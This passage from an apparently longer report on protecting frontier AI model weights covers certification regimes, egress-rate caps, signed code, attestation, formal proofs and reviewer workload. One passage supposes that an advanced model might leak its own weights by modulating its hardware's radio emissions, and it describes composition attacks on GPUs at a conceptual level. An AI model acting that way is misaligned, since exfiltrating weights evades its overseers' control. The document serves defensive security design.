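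Evaluation times also add up. If four layers each took six months to evaluate, and each evaluation had to wait for the one below to finish, the top layer would be certified two years after the bottom layer's release. By then, at NVIDIA's rate, the bottom layer would have changed about eight times, and each major change could reopen the evaluations above it. Laboratories can overlap some of the work, but only by assuming that the lower layers will pass unchanged.

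The second laboratory would also need something definite to attack. A finished card is the same in the laboratory as in use, but a cluster has thousands of machines, its own network layout and settings that its operators adjust daily, so a laboratory test would cover only one site as it was configured that day. This is why cross-domain devices get a site test as well as a laboratory test, and why official responsibility for a whole installation depends on an authorization.

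### Which layers fit which regimes

The case against certification is therefore strong for the cluster and for the large, fast-changing layers, but weak for the small ones. A manufacturer could improve a layer's chances of certification by splitting it. The EU's recommended protection profiles include one for trusted execution environments and one for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip, similar to the part of a GPU that would check signatures and hold keys.

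In the table, "feasible" means a regime could certify the layer and keep the certificate reasonably current. "Feasible if frozen" means it could certify one version, but the operator couldn't change that version without losing cover or waiting for an extension. Under the EUCC patch procedure, some frozen layers could still take critical fixes if the operator accepted code that a laboratory hadn't yet examined. "Not feasible" means the layer is too large or changes too fast, or the regime doesn't provide for it. These ratings are judgements about technical fit, and a product rated "feasible" might still not resist an OC5 attacker.

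| Layer | Common Criteria at EAL6–7 | Common Criteria at EAL4 or below, or to a protection profile | NSA (Type 1 or CSfC) | Cross-domain laboratory | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way link (data diode) | Feasible | Feasible | Not feasible | Feasible | Almost no behaviour to examine, and the design lasts for years; the NSA routes are for encryption |
| Filter for fixed-format messages | Feasible | Feasible | Not feasible | Feasible | A few hundred lines of code with one stable job |
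| Encryptor between sites | Feasible if frozen | Feasible | Feasible | Not feasible | Established requirements, but commercial models have many features and regular updates; it doesn't inspect content |
| GPU startup and key-handling part, if the maker isolates it | Feasible | Feasible | Not feasible | Not feasible | Small, with little reason to change; the NSA has no category for GPUs |
| GPU security and control firmware | Not feasible | Feasible if frozen | Not feasible | Not feasible | Closed code with more than 1,500 types of command, and new versions that arrive with the driver |
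| Server startup code and management controller | Not feasible | Feasible if frozen | Feasible if frozen | Not feasible | A US profile covers them against basic attackers, and the matching NSA category is empty |
| Network-card firmware | Not feasible | Feasible if frozen | Not feasible | Not feasible | Usually closed, with its own update schedule; certifying its encryption part would leave out the rest |
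| Kernel driver and CUDA runtime | Not feasible | Feasible if frozen | Not feasible | Not feasible | A large existing product line with a release about every three months |
| PyTorch and similar libraries | Not feasible | Not feasible | Not feasible | Not feasible | Many outside dependencies, each changing separately, and no single developer to supply the evidence |
| Slurm and Kubernetes | Not feasible | Feasible if frozen | Not feasible | Not feasible | A supplier could sponsor one version, but its security depends on each site's settings |
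| The whole cluster | Not feasible | Not feasible | Not feasible | Not feasible | The layers depend on one another and change separately; an official can authorize the system but no regime certifies it as a product |

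## What a workable assurance process would need

Existing regimes could keep certificates current for a data diode, a message filter or the startup part of a GPU, but not for the driver or the control firmware. A workable process could therefore have the company certify a small, stable part slowly and thoroughly, and recheck everything else at every release.

This works only if the small part can keep the weights in when the rest fails. Let *S* be the slow, certified part, *F* the fast-changing software, and *P* a security claim. An ordinary certificate covers *P*(*S*, *F*₁) for one version of the software and may lapse when *F*₂ arrives. The split needs a stronger result:

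*P*(*S*, *F*) for every *F*, including an *F* that an attacker wrote.

Few security claims have this form. Two that do are "no data can travel backwards along this fibre" and "no more than 50,000 bits per second can leave this room by cable". "The host can't read the weights in the GPU's memory" does not qualify, because the GPU's firmware enforces that restriction. The qualifying claims are much weaker than "nobody can steal the weights", so the designer has to arrange the data centre in a way that lets a few of them cover most of the danger. For the remaining claims, the company needs evidence that can be renewed in days.

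### Weight enclaves and a cap on outgoing data

Under the SL5 Task Force's draft, the protected network has no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, Thiergart and colleagues place what they call weight enclaves, each in a single building. All work that touches a protected model's weights happens in an enclave, including training, inference (running a trained model) and research on the model's inner workings. Staff and AI agents write and test code elsewhere on the protected network, where agents' experiments run on confined machines.

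Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave. The limit relies on the difference in size between a model, which fills terabytes, and the text that people want from it. If the weights take up *W* bytes and the limit is *B* bits per second, a thief who uses the whole connection needs

*t* = 8*W* / *B* seconds.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters stored at one byte each. Copying it at 5,000 bits per second would take more than three years.

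For a larger model, suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the company wants stealing them to take ten years. The limit would be about 51,000 bits per second. At roughly 32 bits per token of English text, that allows about 1,600 tokens per second, enough for 32 AI agents writing 50 tokens per second each. A public chatbot could not run on such a connection. A research group could do more with it by keeping most of the output inside the enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning text from its answers before sending them out. If only a tenth of the text has to leave, the same connection could serve 320 agents.

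The limit protects less than the ten-year figure suggests. A thief might settle for a copy of the model with its numbers rounded to shrink it to a quarter of the original size, which would take two and a half years to extract. If two enclaves hold the same model, the thief can take half from each and finish in half the time, so the company has to set one limit for all copies together. The limit also does little to protect small secrets. A megabyte of research code, which the draft lists among the assets to protect, would get out in under three minutes.

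Thiergart and colleagues say their main assumption is that the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave. They also want the company to monitor the connection for hidden data. But the limit on outgoing data should hold even if the monitoring fails and every program in the enclave is hostile, so it suits slow certification. A laboratory could examine the device that enforces the limit as thoroughly as it would a data diode, and a new GPU driver would not affect the result.

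The cable also has to be the only way for data to leave. The draft requires shielded racks that reduce radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, partly because an advanced model might learn to send data by varying the radio signals its hardware emits. Transfers above the limit, including the full set of weights, have to travel on encrypted physical media. An attacker may therefore find it easier to recruit the people who handle the media than to defeat the limit. The draft requires two authorized people for operations on the weights.

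### Signed code and the accelerator

Only code that has passed testing and carries an approved signature may run in an enclave. The rule covers the GPU's firmware and the individual programs that run on it, and nobody may write code interactively in the enclave. These restrictions don't make *F* harmless, but they limit the versions of *F* that an attacker can run without stealing a signing key or getting malicious code through the tests.

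An attacker might still misuse approved code. For example, one GPU program might copy a block of memory and another might write results to a place where the host computer can read them. Each is harmless alone, but a hostile host could run them one after the other to extract weights. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current accelerators can't prevent it. They suggest that the GPU's firmware could check that programs run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024. Alternatively, the company could merge a whole workload into one program and verify that it leaks nothing. The second option doesn't need the chip maker's help, but it is more work for the company.

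The draft also asks for accelerators that protect the weights when an attacker controls the host or physically attacks the chip. The accelerator itself has to control which memory the host can reach. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification instead depend on a protected area of the server's main processor. Designing such features takes years and has to happen before makers finalise a chip for manufacture, so customers have to request them before then. The draft leaves open whether suitable accelerators will exist in time for the task force's goal, which is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

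### RAND's inference data centre

In August 2026, RAND published a more restrictive design for a data centre that only runs trained models. The design divides the data centre into strict partitions connected by data diodes, the devices that already hold EAL7 certificates. RAND also wants formal proofs for the protocols that carry data between partitions. Each component should have only the features it needs, and the designers trace its design from the initial concept down to the circuits. The software stays fixed.

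This design shrinks the certified part further than the enclaves do and removes much of the reason for rechecking. If the operator can leave *F*₁ in place, evaluators can study it for as long as they like. The operator still has to decide what to do when someone finds a critical flaw in the unchanging software. Strict partitions and one-way links may make the flaw impossible to reach from outside, in which case the operator can wait for a careful fix. The operator has to show this for each flaw and will not always be able to.

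RAND claims that builders can construct such a facility today with proven technology, which seems to conflict with the task force's doubt about accelerators. Both may be right, since much of the difference comes from what each facility has to do. The task force wants to protect laboratories that train models and automate research, with many people and programs near the weights, and it requires the accelerator to resist attacks from its own host. RAND's facility has no training, few connections and little physical access, so the building and the partitions can provide more of the protection.

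RAND's claim is also limited. A facility built from proven parts still has to be proven as a whole, and RAND recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, the stages where problems with how the parts work together usually appear. It recommends these data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that the restrictions rule out general use.

Another weakness of any inference site is that the weights come from somewhere else. A state that can't break into the site can try to steal them from the training cluster or from backups of the training run. Unless the company protects those equally well, the secure site mainly guards against threats that arise after the model arrives, such as tampering with it or spying on its users.

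### Evidence that the company can renew at every release

A company that trains models can't freeze its software, so it has to recheck the layers that change. For each release, a useful recheck has to establish whether the shipped program was built from the source code that reviewers read, whether the changes are safe, whether every machine runs the approved version, and whether earlier proofs still hold.

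Reproducible builds make it possible to check whether a released program matches its source code. Two teams compile the same source on separate machines and compare the resulting files, bit by bit, with each other and with the maker's release. If they all match, nobody inserted anything while the maker was compiling the program. Reading the source alone would miss such an insertion. In 2020, attackers added a malicious file to software from the American company SolarWinds during compilation, so customers received code that the developers had never written.

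Exact matches take preparation, because compilers often record the time, folder names or other details that differ between machines. The manufacturer's signature will also differ, so the teams remove it before comparing. If both teams use the same compromised compiler, their files will match and both will be wrong. The method also requires the source code, which outsiders don't have for NVIDIA's GPU firmware. Under the task force's draft, accelerators accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so a company could compare its own build with the manufacturer's but could not run its own.

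Reviewers then examine the source code changes since the last approved release, as they already do in the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme. Reading only the changes saves a great deal of work, but a small change can make old code dangerous, so reviewers also need to check the code that calls each changed function.

Attestation shows what the machines are running. In NVIDIA's scheme, a customer compares the GPU's signed report with a list of correct hashes that NVIDIA supplies. A company that had reproduced and reviewed a release could keep its own list and send the weights only to machines whose reports match it. An attacker would then gain nothing by adding a malicious version to NVIDIA's list, but could still succeed by stealing NVIDIA's signing keys and forging reports. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to check attestation continuously and keep logs that reveal any tampering.

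An attestation report only identifies the code. Irregular, a security company that published a white paper on confidential inference with Anthropic, describes attestation as letting people confirm that a program keeps data safe and doesn't leak it, but confirming that also requires a review of the code.

The draft adds a physical check. Before accepting accelerators, the company tests a sample to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that the attestation is valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The company could repeat these tests after every update. The tests are better at finding faults common to a whole batch than at finding a few altered chips. If an attacker has tampered with 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000, a random sample of 300 has only a 26% chance of including at least one of them, and a well-hidden implant might pass the tests anyway.

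### What a proof costs to write and to keep

The fourth kind of evidence is a formal proof, which a computer can recheck after each change. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose developers proved that its C code does what its specification requires. In their 2009 paper, Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that the kernel had about 8,700 lines of code and that the proof took about 20 person-years, including the time spent developing tools and methods. That is roughly 435 lines per person-year. They expected the proof for a second, similar kernel to take about six person-years.

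At the first rate, a million lines of firmware would take 2,300 person-years. This estimate is crude, because the tools have improved and the code would be different in kind, but it rules out proving a whole GPU stack correct by hand.

The work needed to update a proof after a code change varies widely. One new system call, which bundled a few existing operations, took the seL4 team a day to write and less than a week to prove. Adding a new way for programs to reply to messages affected less than 5% of the code, but redoing the proof took about a person-year because the change broke properties that the rest of the proof relied on. A company with seven days to install a critical fix can't know in advance which kind of change it will get. Proofs therefore suit parts with stable interfaces, and the company needs a rule for what to do when a proof fails and nobody can repair it in time.

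*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, from the newsletter Strange Attractor, adds that some programming languages lack verification tools and that developers don't always adopt verified code. A proof about a slower replacement for part of the driver protects nobody if the company keeps running the original.

AI may change the cost. A computer checks each step of a formal proof, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote it. An AI system can propose a proof, and if the checker accepts it, the proof is as good as a human's. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe how this works on cryptographic code that is already in use:

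1. A tool translates the program from Rust, a programming language, into Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs.
2. Existing libraries supply a mathematical definition of what the program should compute.
3. AI provers from two companies write the proofs that connect the program to the definition.

Cryptography is a favourable case because its algorithms already have exact mathematical definitions. A GPU's control firmware, which handles more than 1,500 types of command, has no such definition. The method also relies on translating code from Rust, and much of the software in a GPU server is written in other languages.

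A harder test is under way on the Linux kernel. According to Galois' *High Voltage*, the formal-methods company Galois and Math, Inc. are using AI to try to verify about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, which creates encrypted connections. These lines carry out the handshake, in which two computers agree on keys. At the rate of the original seL4 verification, the work would take nearly three person-years. RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology conceived and funded the project, which its organisers present as a stress test, so the attempt may fail.

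RAND has also studied whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which artificial intelligence runs", according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). The seL4 figures suggest that the answer will depend on AI provers reducing the effort of maintaining proofs as well as writing them. A prover that could repair a broken proof overnight would be more useful to an operator than one that could prove a whole kernel correct in a year.

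### An urgent driver fix, hour by hour

In a hypothetical case, a GPU maker releases a fix for a critical driver flaw, and the release also contains new control firmware. The maker has agreed to share the source code of its changes, which total 2,400 lines. Two people have to read each line, at 150 lines an hour, so four reviewers share 32 hours of work.

| Hours after release | What happens |
|---|---|
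| 0–3 | Engineers work out whether an attacker inside the enclave could use the flaw. They find that it needs one rarely used command, and they block that command |
| 3–9 | Two teams build the release from source on separate machines. Apart from the signature, their files match the maker's |
| 9–33 | Four reviewers read the changes, for eight hours each. Computers rerun the proofs, and one proof fails |
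| 33–45 | An engineer finds that the maker has reordered two checks, and repairs the proof. Reviewers confirm that nobody weakened the property it proves. The company formally proposes the change |
| 45–69 | Testers install the release on spare servers, repeat the acceptance tests and try to attack the changed code |
| 69–72 | Two people who did none of the work approve the release. The company adds its hashes to the approved list |
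| 72–96 | Operators install it on 1% of the servers and check the attestation reports |
| 96–144 | Operators update the remaining servers in batches, then remove the old version's hashes, so a server that still runs it can't obtain the weights |
| 168 | RAND's seven-day deadline for critical updates |

The process finishes a day early and includes RAND's 24-hour wait between proposing and submitting a change. For up to six days, some servers run a driver with a known flaw, but the cap on outgoing data keeps working because its certificate never depended on the driver. This is the main benefit of the split, and it lets the company spend six days on the review.

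The schedule depends heavily on the size of the release. If the maker had combined the fix with three months of new features and changed 24,000 lines, the same four reviewers would need two working weeks just to read the changes. A company that wants this process therefore has to persuade the maker to release urgent fixes separately, and to keep producing them for older versions.

A training run makes the last stage harder. Thousands of GPUs work on the same calculation, so operators can't update them in batches while the run continues. They have to save the model's state, stop, update everything and restart. The saved state is a full copy of the weights. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that existing standards don't adequately cover these copies, and that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to respond to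 an attack.

After the update, an outside laboratory could repeat a sample of the review over the next month. If it found a problem, the company would take the release off the approved list, and the servers would lose access to the weights until they switched to an approved release. Under the European patch procedure, the laboratory also examines the patch after deployment, but without the evidence that the company would gather in the first three days of this process.

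### Who does the evaluating

In the example, the company did almost everything itself. Thiergart and colleagues take a similar approach to buildings, with the company's own security officer accrediting each site. But they list as an open question whether this "provides meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation". The same question applies to every release of a driver.

Only a company's own team could work at the speed of the example, because it knows the site and has access at any hour. But its managers also answer for the cost of a halted training run, and they might accept a failed proof or a rushed review to avoid a halt, which is the weakness Nevo described.

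Commercial laboratories are more independent, but they usually work for the firm whose product they evaluate, and they lack classified knowledge of how states attack. Government teams have that knowledge, but there are few of them, they choose their own priorities, and secrecy rules may stop them from explaining a finding. An intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in a widely used GPU might want to keep it secret for use in its own operations.

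RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven US regimes that enforce security standards in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that these regimes depend on four elements: an institution with authority and expertise, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Security gaps were more frequent where one of these was weak. The report also outlined and rated four governance approaches for AI.

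| Approach | Who checks, and how | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | A new government institute, with inspections and its own penetration testing | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Outside assessors, as a condition of selling to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Outside auditors and an industry committee | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
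| Self-regulation with government help | No formal check | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the team's judgements about regimes that don't exist yet. Only the mandatory version explicitly aims to address attacks by states, and only that version uses government penetration tests to verify compliance. It would need a new law. A company could arrange part of this sooner, since the fourth approach includes giving AI developers more access to government penetration testing and staff vetting.

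Little of what the four elements require is in place for SL5. The requirements are a preliminary draft, compliance is voluntary, and the company checks itself. The most practical arrangement would be for the company's engineers to handle each release and an outside laboratory to check a sample of their work afterwards. Government teams could spend their limited time on the parts that change slowly, such as the cap on outgoing data, and on occasional test attacks against a whole site. The laboratory would have to report to someone other than the manager who pays for it, such as an official who can suspend the site's authorization.

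### A standard to evaluate against

Evaluators also need a standard to test against. The US government's AI Action Plan called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and NIST has begun with an analysis of threats, which Guo and Tomlinson published as a draft in July 2026, with comments open until 25 September. The draft covers only the computing environment. Separate work covers the site, the building, the supply chain and the staff. The draft is meant as a basis for later security guidelines, so laboratories cannot yet certify anything against it.

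Guo and Tomlinson's paper supports the idea of renewing evidence. They argue that ordinary audits, which record a single moment, don't suit systems whose models and data change all the time, and that operators need automatic logging as changes happen. They are mainly concerned with data and regulation, but a certificate for one version of a driver also goes out of date when the driver changes. They also mention that some high-security sites could limit the rate at which data enters and leaves.

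Several groups are working on standards in parallel. The agenda for NIST's July workshop (NIST, 2026) includes talks on the task force's SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3, a framework for AI data centres from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a version of the US rules for intelligence facilities adapted to AI data centres. SL3, the level meant to protect against criminals and insiders, is a more realistic goal than SL5 for most operators, but an SL3 standard would leave the hardest questions to the SL5 draft.

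The Foundation for American Innovation recommends building on NIST's general controls and adding what AI training needs, as the SL5 draft does. This is quicker than starting afresh, and auditors know the format. But such controls mainly concern an organisation and its systems, and the SL5 draft leaves much of the testing detail to general supply-chain guidance. A control can require a company to assess its accelerators without specifying how deeply it must examine their firmware. A usable standard would need to set that depth for each layer and the time allowed for each recheck.

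### Reviewers and source code

The scarcity of evaluators is a serious objection to the whole scheme. Suppose seven layers each have a critical fix every five months, the rate that RAND's count implies for OpenSSL, and each fix takes 80 hours of skilled work. Suppose each layer also has four ordinary releases a year with 24,000 changed lines, which two people read in full. By this rough estimate, the fixes take about 1,300 hours a year and the ordinary releases about 9,000, enough work in total for six or seven full-time reviewers.

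That is affordable for a company that spends billions on computers. But few people can find subtle flaws in GPU firmware, and chip makers, intelligence agencies and criminals also want to hire them. The estimate may also be low, since a release that changed 240,000 lines would need ten times the reading. AI companies could share the work, because they run much of the same code. If five companies each reviewed the same driver, they would need five times the staff to learn roughly the same thing. But an attacker who bribed one shared reviewer could get a flaw approved at every company, so some duplicate review is worth the expense.

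Chip makers may refuse to show their source code. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that AI hardware has few suppliers, which leaves buyers with little leverage. An AI company that needs every GPU it can get is in a poor position to insist. It could make the request easier to accept by sending reviewers to read the code at the maker's offices without taking a copy. It would also help if large customers and the government asked together, ideally while the maker was still designing the chip.

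Makers are understandably hesitant to show their source code to independent reviewers, because each reviewer is another person a state might recruit, and an attacker with the code could find flaws faster. Independent review is worth that risk only if the maker's own reviewers miss things, and the history of certified smartcard chips suggests they would.

If a maker does refuse, the company has to rely on measures that don't need the maker's help, such as capping outgoing data or merging a workload into a single verified program. Neither can show that the hardware is what the buyer ordered. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US Department of Commerce work with the Homeland Security and Defense departments to map the supply chains of AI data centres, which can't be done by reviewing source code.

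### Proofs and reviews of the wrong property

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification can be wrong. A specification meant to cap outgoing data might limit the device to *B* bits per second through its data port and omit the port for status messages. The proof would succeed, and the model weights could still leave through the status port. Kathleen Fisher of RAND and Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services discuss how assumptions, specifications and proofs have to combine to give a guarantee in *The Great Security Update*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution.

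A proof's assumptions can matter as much as its specification. The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works correctly and that any device able to write directly to memory is trustworthy or under control. GPUs can write directly to memory, so if a server ran seL4 beneath an NVIDIA driver, the kernel's proof would depend partly on unproven GPU firmware.

AI provers make this problem more important because they remove the slow work through the code during which a person used to notice that the specification was wrong. If an AI system writes both the specification and the proof, the checker will accept a valid proof even if the claim it proves is useless. People therefore need to read the specification even if they read nothing else, which is another reason to keep the certified part small.

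*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a more systematic way to decide what to specify. It applies STPA, a safety engineering method, to an AI data centre under attack by a state. STPA starts from the losses the owner wants to prevent and works towards the controls that have to hold. One executive who gave feedback valued it for leading from security goals and assumptions to "concrete plans and assurances". The team needed experts in each subject to refine the results accurately, and a facilitator whenever it departed from the standard process. Writing good specifications therefore requires the same scarce people as the reviews.

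Independent checks reduce the risk further. One team can write the specification, and a second team that hasn't read it can attack the finished device. If the attack succeeds and the proof still holds, the specification was incomplete.

### What the process does to research

The restrictions would slow researchers' daily work, because in an enclave they can't type a command, see the result and try another. If testing and signing a new program took a day, a researcher who now makes twenty small changes a day to a tool for studying the model's inner workings could make only one. The draft would reduce this problem by letting experiments run outside the enclaves on models that need less protection, but that doesn't help with questions about the newest model.

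Training across several buildings might become impossible. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could exchange updates once a day on physical media. That would require training methods that work with far less communication than usual, and the task force asks for ideas.

Nevo warns that a company that accepts these burdens alone will fall behind its competitors. The task force proposes preparing now and applying the full restrictions later. It wants companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, so researchers could work normally until a model was dangerous enough to justify the change.

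INTEGRITY-178B took at least 32 months to evaluate, and even the Fort Fox diode may have taken more than a year. A company that waited until it needed SL5 before submitting its boundary devices would get the certificates long after the six-month goal had passed. To meet the goal, it would have to start the slow evaluations years earlier, when they bring no commercial benefit, and decide by then which parts of its design it is willing to leave unchanged.
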